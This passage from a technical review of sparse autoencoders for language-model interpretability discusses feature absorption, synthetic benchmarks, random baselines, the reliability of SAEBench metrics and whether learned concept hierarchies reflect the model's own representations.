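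$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lvert d_j^\top v_{\pi(j)} \rvert.$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $d_j$ is latent $j$'s decoder direction and $v_{\pi(j)}$ is the direction of its paired feature, both unit vectors. To score firing, the benchmark treats each latent as a classifier for the feature its decoder direction most resembles, and averages the F1 scores.

Absorption lowers the parent latent's F1 score and the child latent's cosine similarity with its feature. After full absorption in the four-feature experiment, the parent latent's decoder still matches the parent feature perfectly, but the latent fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. The child latent fires exactly when the child is present, but its decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child feature.

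A good match in direction doesn't guarantee that a latent ever fires on its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked at features that had a matching latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The matching latent never fired on its feature in 9% of cases in a well-trained SAE and 77% of cases in a deliberately degraded one.

### How the designs compare

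Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The table shows the benchmark website's results for an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most frequent features an average input contains.

| Design | Firing (F1) | Directions (MCC) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
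| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.556 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with the highest F1 of any design at any L0 (about 0.88), but their lead depended on L0. When L0 was lowered from 25 to 20, F1 rose to 0.82 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU and fell to 0.86 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK was also slightly ahead on directions at an L0 of 20, with 0.753 against 0.746. The website attributes the improvement in BatchTopK and JumpReLU to absorption. This makes sense, because an SAE with absorption needs fewer active latents per input, so at an L0 of 25 it has to activate some that shouldn't be active. Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents at low L0, which may explain their decline.

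Supervised probes did better than every SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, with an average F1 of 0.974. The probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, so SAEs can't be expected to match them. But the result shows that the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly.

Matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest F1 but the best reconstruction. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though both their recovery scores fell. The researchers conclude that the step-by-step encoder reduces its error by using accidental overlaps between unrelated features. This could be another reason, besides absorption,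 for the design's poor results on language models.

The researchers also made the features more correlated, which generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if SAEs mix correlated features. When they made feature strengths vary more, the direction scores improved but F1 fell, because weak features were hard to distinguish from interference. At the highest variation, SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best direction scores, and the researchers don't know why.

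An appendix tests a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and up to six levels below each root. At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs still had the best recovery scores and matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction. Complete trees would have 127 features each, or 16,256 in total. Nearly every feature would belong to a tree, so the test changes the number of features in hierarchies as well as the depth.

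### What the benchmark assumes

SAEs can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis holds. In SynthSAEBench every feature is a direction, yet no design recovered them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute SAEs' poor performance on language models to their designs and training, rather than to the common explanation that the hypothesis may be only partly true. But their results don't show that the hypothesis holds in language models, where it could be partly false and the SAEs could also be flawed.

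Some of the failure also comes from dictionary size, since the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Of the 34 features in an average input, about nine are not among the 4,096 most frequent. Even an SAE with a latent for each of those 4,096 would miss these nine, so training would favour hedging. A perfect score is possible with 4,096 latents, but the training loss doesn't favour it. The researchers consider this shortage of latents realistic, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, and they want designs that recover features cleanly anyway.

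The built-in hierarchy suits Matryoshka SAEs unusually well. The program gives the highest frequencies to the roots, the next highest to their children, and so on down the trees. The top three levels have 128 + 512 + 2,048 = 2,688 features, so the 4,096 most frequent features include every parent, 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level, and none of the features outside the trees. An SAE that learns the most frequent features is therefore tested only on hierarchical ones.

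Matryoshka training tends to put frequent features first, and in these data the frequent features are always the general ones. The shortest prefix also had 128 latents, one for each root. Researchers can't count on either match in a language model. The deeper hierarchy also had 128 roots, so testing on it doesn't show whether prefix size matters.

Absorption is also unusually easy in these data. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's, so the ratio between them stays fairly constant, and a child latent can add the parent direction in nearly the right amount. Peng and colleagues' argument that a large enough SAE can avoid absorption relied on this ratio varying widely. A design that resists absorption may therefore have a bigger advantage on these data than on a language model.

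Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they could not know the right number of features or the right amounts of hierarchy and correlation. They present the benchmark as a minimum test that a design should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language model.

### A test that most designs fail

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with no hierarchy. The data had 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and an L0 of 20, which was also the average number of features present at a time.

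When every feature was equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. The data must therefore contain enough information to find them, and the other three designs must fail because of how they are built or trained.

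The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The gap is surprisingly large given how similar BatchTopK is to TopK.

In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

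These results look very different from those of SynthSAEBench, but so do the tests:

| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks* |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Features in an average input | 34 | 20 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees | None |
| Rarest features | About 1 in 2,000 inputs | 1 in 316,000 inputs, in the realistic version |
| Direction score covers | Features paired with a latent | Every feature |

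Interference is stronger in the data of Korznikov and colleagues than in SynthSAEBench. If all features are equally strong and their directions are random, the other 19 features present add interference of about $\sqrt{19/100} = 0.44$ to a reading along one feature's direction, compared with about $\sqrt{33/768} = 0.21$ in SynthSAEBench.

The scores also treat missing features differently. SynthSAEBench does not penalize an SAE for the 12,288 features that have no latent, while *Sanity Checks* counts every missed feature against it. In the realistic version of *Sanity Checks*, about half of the features are rarer than any in SynthSAEBench.

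Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, taking each true feature's highest similarity to any latent and averaging the results.

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, although they had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The results conflict partly because the two groups tested different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, and in their results at an L0 of 20, BatchTopK also did slightly better than Matryoshka on directions. Korznikov and colleagues didn't score firing, where Matryoshka's lead had been largest.

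Averaging over every feature could also explain some of the low numbers. Korznikov and colleagues don't give the width of these SAEs, but suppose they had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the features had a match of 0.75, and the rest had only the chance similarity of about 0.15. The average would then be 0.30, close to the scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka at an L0 of 20. This doesn't explain why TopK scored so much higher. The evidence for Matryoshka's lead on artificial data is therefore strongest for firing, at an L0 near the number of features the SAE can represent.

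### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues tested on language models whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained three restricted versions of several designs. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second trained its decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third kept its encoder directions fixed and learned only its decoder and firing thresholds.

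The table shows BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160. The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others, for example moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
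| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another language model could also describe the latents of the version with limited decoder movement almost as well as those of a trained SAE (0.88 versus 0.90). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomizes the language model itself. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained ones. So a latent can be easy to describe without corresponding to anything the language model learned.

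Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their abstract compares trained SAEs with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained SAE reconstructed significantly better in all 30, and did better on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

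The baseline with limited decoder movement can also still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to a feature at right angles to that point. By comparison, latent 1085 in Gemma supplied "starts with S" with a similarity of only 0.12. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

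The researchers present these results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend training such baselines alongside any new design. They didn't measure absorption, so their experiments don't show whether a partly random SAE would also get a good absorption score.

### Which SAEBench scores are reliable

The case for Matryoshka SAEs on language models rests largely on SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues found that their advantage in separating concepts grew with SAE size. Two of the tests that Bussmann and colleagues used to support the design, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), have since performed poorly in an audit by Chanin. Both tests remove latents and check which classifiers get worse.

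Chanin first ran each of the six evaluations in the audit five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by more than about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
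| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the minimum reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. Such minimums account only for the noise from repeating a measurement. Retraining the same design adds more noise, so a comparison between two designs needs a gap larger than the minimum.

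Chanin then checked three of the evaluations (probing, SCR and TPP) against the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE recovered the true directions. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the higher setting. Even with 10 latents removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

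The SCR correlation also depended on the data. With 10 latents removed, it was 0.90 on one variant of SynthSAEBench and −0.10 on another, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

On Gemma, SCR and TPP scores sometimes fell as training continued, and with 500 latents removed they fell in all four SAEs that Chanin followed through 1.5 billion training tokens. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. This weakens two results favouring Matryoshka SAEs and some of the evidence for the balanced version in *Feature Hedging*.

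Probing did better, especially the version with 113 datasets, but it can miss errors in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The scores for probing and automated interpretability barely changed, because both depend only on when latents fire. These two methods could detect the gaps that absorption leaves in a parent latent's firing, but not the parent direction that absorption adds to a child latent's decoder. SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores collapsed after the shuffle, so these tests respond to a badly broken decoder.

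Small changes to a design are even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, differing only in whether each training step sampled one, two, three or four prefixes. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants despite the noise. Four of these were basic reconstruction and activity measures, two were probing scores from the larger set of datasets, and one was RAVEL's main score. On nine of the other scores, a different variant scored best for each seed.

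The other 27 scores may still be useful, since the variants may have been equally good at what those scores measure. The scores' rankings agreed more when Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 among the Matryoshka variants. SAEBench can therefore help researchers choose between very different designs, but one run is poor evidence for a small improvement.

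The audit did not cover the absorption score, so it doesn't show how large a difference in that score must be to be reliable. Noise is unlikely to explain the large gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, but it could explain the small gap between C2R and OrtSAE. Researchers could check the absorption score directly on SynthSAEBench, because its true parent and child features are known.

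## Whether the learned hierarchy is the model's own

Without a list of a language model's true features, anyone who calls absorption an error has to argue for what the model represents.

### The case against an absorbed dictionary

For the word "short", the argument combines three observations:

1. A linear probe can read "starts with S" from the model's activations on "short".
2. The model uses the probe's direction when it names the first letter.
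3. The "starts with S" latent is silent on "short".

If all three hold, a reader who takes the latent's label literally will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

The latent's failure to activate is the easiest observation to check, because researchers can run the SAE on the word. For the original absorption rate, Chanin and colleagues counted only tokens that the probe classified correctly, so the probe's success on those tokens is also certain. The dispute is mostly about how a probe's direction relates to the model.

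Shi and colleagues object that absorption rates compare latents with supervised probe directions rather than with the model's own units. A researcher picks the concept and labels the data, so a probe can succeed on a concept that isn't one of those units. Suppose a model has 26 orthogonal directions, one for each first letter. The sum of the directions for A to M gives a reading of 1 on words that start with those letters and 0 on other words. A probe for "first half of the alphabet" would therefore work perfectly, but it would not be a flaw in an SAE to lack a latent for that concept.

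Causal tests can rule out arbitrary probes of this kind. In the "short" ablations, removing the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction left the latent with no significant effect on the model's answer. The alphabet probe would fail the same test. Its direction, scaled to length 1, has an inner product of $1/\sqrt{13}$ with the direction for B, so removing it from a "B" latent leaves $1 - 1/13$, or about 92%, of the B component. Ablating the latent after this removal would still have most of its original effect.

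Even so, the ablation can't distinguish a model with two features active on "short" from one with a single "short" feature whose direction happens to include $s$. The activation vector is $s + w$ in both cases, so later layers receive the same input and the ablation has the same effect.

On Shi and colleagues' scale of evidence, accessibility means that a decoder can read the feature accurately, identification means that a method has recovered the feature's own direction, and causal deployment means that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way. The probe supports accessibility and the ablation supports causal deployment, but neither establishes identification. These two results are enough to show that the absorbed latent is a bad detector for "starts with S", but researchers would also need identification to show that the absorbed dictionary lists the wrong features.

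A model also doesn't necessarily keep correlated features apart. Shi and colleagues describe small networks, studied by Prieto and colleagues, in which correlated features help reconstruct one another and their directions cluster. A dictionary that merged such features could describe the network correctly even if it didn't match the list of features that generated the data.

There is also little causal evidence outside spelling. The full test, with the probe direction removed, covers one latent in one dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that the broader absorption rates have no estimate of false positives. Neither SAEBench's scoring nor the scoring of concept families in GPT-2 uses ablation.

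### Parent concepts other than first letters

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known early evidence for hierarchy in a model's own geometry. They estimated directions for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and found the orthogonality between parents and residuals described earlier. Two posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, replied that this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Later work derived the same pattern from word co-occurrence alone.

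Showing that a model uses a parent concept takes an intervention, because geometry alone can't establish it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they used a linear map to approximate the model's computation between an earlier and a later layer. They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", in the activations for its children.

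They tuned the method on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. Across the four models, accuracy was 74–84% with the correct parent labels and below 2% when the researchers shuffled the labels among parents at the same level.

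To test whether a model uses a parent's direction, the researchers subtracted it, added another parent's, and checked whether the model now preferred the new parent. In Llama 3.1 8B this worked 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. On organisms in Qwen3 14B, however, the parent could be read with 80% accuracy, but the edits worked only 12% of the time. Edits involving research topics worked less than 20% of the time in all four models. So a model doesn't always use what a probe can read, or at least the direction that best reads a parent isn't always the one that controls the answer.

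Sakata and colleagues also tried editing only an item's direct parent, then asked the model about its more distant ancestors. If they changed Tokyo's country from Japan to China, the answers for "Eastern Asia" and "Asia" should stay the same. If they changed it to France, those answers should become "Western Europe" and "Europe". For places in Llama 3.1 8B, shared ancestors remained the top answer 85% of the time. When all three levels were supposed to change, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

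Simple addition would produce much of this. Suppose each country's direction is the sum of a continent part, a region part and a part of its own. The difference between China and Japan then contains only the two countries' own parts, because the shared parts cancel:

$$(a + e + c) - (a + e + j) = c - j.$$

Here $a$ stands for Asia, $e$ for Eastern Asia, and $c$ and $j$ for what is specific to China and Japan. The difference between France and Japan includes the difference between Europe and Asia, so the edit itself would change the continent. That would explain why the continent could change more often than the country. If the model worked out the continent from the new country, we would expect the country to change more often than the continent. Sakata and colleagues say that their results don't establish a step-by-step process through the intermediate ancestors.

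These experiments support the view that models often carry usable information about a parent concept on inputs that contain its child. They involved no SAEs, so they don't show whether parent latents fail to activate on those inputs. Each child in the hierarchies also had only one parent, and the researchers kept only relations that the model already answered correctly.

### Word families in Pythia-160M

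*HiPACE* looks for traces of hierarchy in SAE dictionaries. It uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of a family's children into one parent direction, and predicts this collapse when the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this threshold predicts anything about public TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M.

They had preregistered a test, fixing the measure and the pass mark before seeing the results. For each of 50 WordNet families with 4–10 children, they ran prompts containing one child at a time and recorded which latent was strongest on each prompt. The family's score was the share of prompts accounted for by the most common of these latents. Families with a higher threshold should collapse less and so have lower scores. The test required a correlation between threshold and score of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41.

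Zhang and colleagues trace the correlation's wrong sign to family size. They had used the number of children in the family, $K$, in place of the number present at once. The factor $K/(K-1)$ is 1.33 for a family of four and 1.11 for a family of ten, so small families have higher thresholds. Small families also get higher scores, because a latent wins a quarter of the prompts by chance in a family of four but only a tenth in a family of ten. When they subtracted this chance level, the correlation fell to nearly zero, so the result neither contradicts nor supports the theory. The same test also failed on Pythia-410M.

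They then replaced the measure with one based on the dictionary's directions:

$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j}.$$

Each $s$ measures how closely a direction estimated from the model's activations matches the SAE's decoder directions, so a large gap means that the dictionary matches the parent better than its children. The details of the procedure, including a different way of estimating the parent direction at layer 6 and layer 11, were chosen on the original 50 families. The procedure was then applied unchanged to new families. The table gives partial correlations between the gap and the predicted threshold, controlling for family size.

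| | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| Layer 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

Freezing the procedure makes the second column a fair test, although the hypothesis it tests was formed after the first hypothesis failed. As a further control, Zhang and colleagues replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of the 500 shuffled sets gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer. The shuffled families did not match the real ones in word frequency or similarity of spelling, so either factor could still explain part of the result.

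The meaning of the correlation is less clear. At a fixed family size, the threshold depends only on $\alpha^2$, the size of the part specific to each child. The correlation therefore shows only that dictionaries match the parent less well, relative to the children, when the children's activations differ more from one another. The theory predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that the parent direction is harder to estimate when the children differ more.

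Finally, the researchers added these directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured the change in its score for the parent category relative to the alternatives.

| Change to the activations | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
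| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The results with reversed and random directions show that the effect depends on the direction and isn't a side effect of disturbing the model. But the parent and child directions had exactly the same effect, so the experiment found a region of activation space, shared by the family, that influences the answer, but no parent unit separate from the children. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose repeating the test with the shared part removed from the child directions. Removing the parent direction had a much smaller effect than adding it, so it is uncertain how much the model normally relies on that direction.

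### What changes with the random seed

Retraining an SAE from a different random start can show whether its latents are specific to one run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. All 96 received the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run.

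The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable latents. They also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. First-letter latents also respond to spelling, so they may be among the less reproducible ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test them.

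The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues found a possible reason using artificial data, in which they created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run found a different one. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

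The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a parent and its child. A clean dictionary has the directions $s$ and $w$, while a fully absorbed one has $s$ and $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$. Both pairs span the same plane, so two runs could learn the same plane but differ in absorption. Matching decoder directions would also miss this difference, because the parent directions are identical and the child directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7. Researchers would have to compare when the latents fire.

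Agreement between runs also can't rule out that the training objective produced the hierarchy, because every run shares that objective. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible of the designs they compared, with up to 81% of their latents stable. Yet in the simple parent-and-child case, any L1 penalty rewards absorption, so an SAE could absorb the same parent into the same child in all 96 runs.

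### Split and absorbed dictionaries as related descriptions

Since matching latents one to one breaks down when one dictionary has split or absorbed what another keeps whole, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, let a latent correspond to several others in different proportions. They use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. Moving weight from latent $j$ in one dictionary to latent $k$ in the other costs

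$$c_{jk} = 2\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The cost is 0 for latents that fire in exact proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together.

If one base64 latent splits into three that fire on separate inputs, each receives the share of the original's weight that comes from its own inputs.

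For absorption, the four-feature experiment from earlier gives a worked example. In the clean dictionary, the average squared activations match the features' frequencies, 0.25 for the parent and 0.05 for the child. In the absorbed dictionary with unit-length decoders, the parent latent fires on 20% of inputs, which gives 0.20. The child latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on 5%, which gives 0.10. Applying the result of Suvorikova and colleagues to these two latents in each dictionary gives the following plan, with all entries as shares of the total weight:

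| Clean dictionary | Moves to the parent latent with a gap | Moves to the absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent (83.3%) | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Child latent (16.7%) | 0% | 16.7% |

A fifth of the clean parent latent's weight goes to the absorbing latent, matching the fraction of the parent's inputs that the child covers. The absorbing latent gets half its weight from the parent and half from the child. On this account, absorption moves a measurable part of one latent's function to another.

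The plan works equally well in the opposite direction, though, so it doesn't favour either dictionary, and it doesn't refer to features of the language model. It also depends on the idealised conditions that the parent and child fire in proportion whenever both are present and that no other latents compete for the weight.

Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that different measures of similarity can disagree completely. Even when two SAEs both reconstruct the activations exactly, a latent from one and a latent from the other can have identical decoder directions but never fire together, or fire in proportion but have orthogonal decoder directions. In the worked example, the two parent latents have identical decoder directions, but their activations have a similarity of 0.89, as would their effects on the output if the later layers were linear. Comparing only the decoders would therefore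 overstate how similarly the two dictionaries behave.

Suvorikova and colleagues' experiments on real language models compared SAEs that differed in random seed, so their account of absorption remains untested on trained dictionaries. In a tiny model trained on TinyStories, they found a pair of latents that matched only partially. Both latents fire on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, almost 99% of one latent's weight moved to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's weight. The second latent may be broader, or it may fire more strongly. They caution that such shares don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

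### Text, model and training objective

The feature hierarchy a researcher finds in an SAE can come from the text, the language model or the SAE's training objective, and often comes from more than one of these.

A hierarchy among latents can come from the text because some concepts imply others in any sample. Every "short" token starts with S, so a latent that detects the letter will fire wherever a latent that detects the word does, even if the model never connects the two. Text can also shape geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* observes that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and proves that word vectors built from such a pattern separate broad branches before finer ones. In its example, one main direction of variation separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from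 trees.

Vectors from Gemma 2B's output layer followed the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels. Assigning parents at random removed the right angles between parents and residuals in both Gemma and the co-occurrence model, which counts against the idea that the pattern appears for any pair of concepts. A hierarchy that a model picked up from word statistics is still in the model, so these results concern where the geometry came from, not whether later layers use it.

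The training objective can add or remove links between parents and children. A gate guarantees coverage for any assignment of children to parents, and Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka training supplies a nested order in advance. Absorption instead hides a parent that the model may well use. Training may also fail to reach the dictionary that best satisfies the objective, even when reconstruction is nearly perfect, as in the 200 training runs of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

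Different comparisons would separate the three sources:

| Comparison | If the tree comes from the text | If it comes from the model | If it comes from the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same SAE design on a randomly initialised model that reads the same text | Tree remains | Tree disappears | Tree remains |
| Train different SAE designs on the same activations | Tree remains | Tree remains | Tree changes |
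| Change the parent and child parts of an activation separately | No separate effects expected | Each part changes its own answers | No separate effects expected |

Gerasimov and colleagues made a comparison like the one in the first row, but for individual latents rather than trees. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable collapsed. Stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something the model learned. The same control would be easy to apply to a published tree by checking how many of its links also appear in an SAE trained on the random model.

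Only the separate edits in the last row test whether the model treats parent and child as separate features. For "short", a researcher could estimate the "starts with S" direction from other S-words, so that it includes nothing specific to "short". The first edit would replace that direction with the "starts with B" direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the model has a separate parent feature, it should now give B as the first letter but still give "long" as the opposite. The second edit would replace the part specific to "short" with the part specific to another S-word, which should change the opposite but leave the first letter as S.

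If both edits worked, the clean dictionary would be the better description, because its two latents would match two properties that the model can vary independently. If the direction from other S-words had no effect on "short", or if changing the letter also disrupted the meaning, a single merged latent might be more accurate. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a "short" that starts with B is an activation the model never produces by itself. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the damage comes simply from pushing the model into an unnatural state.
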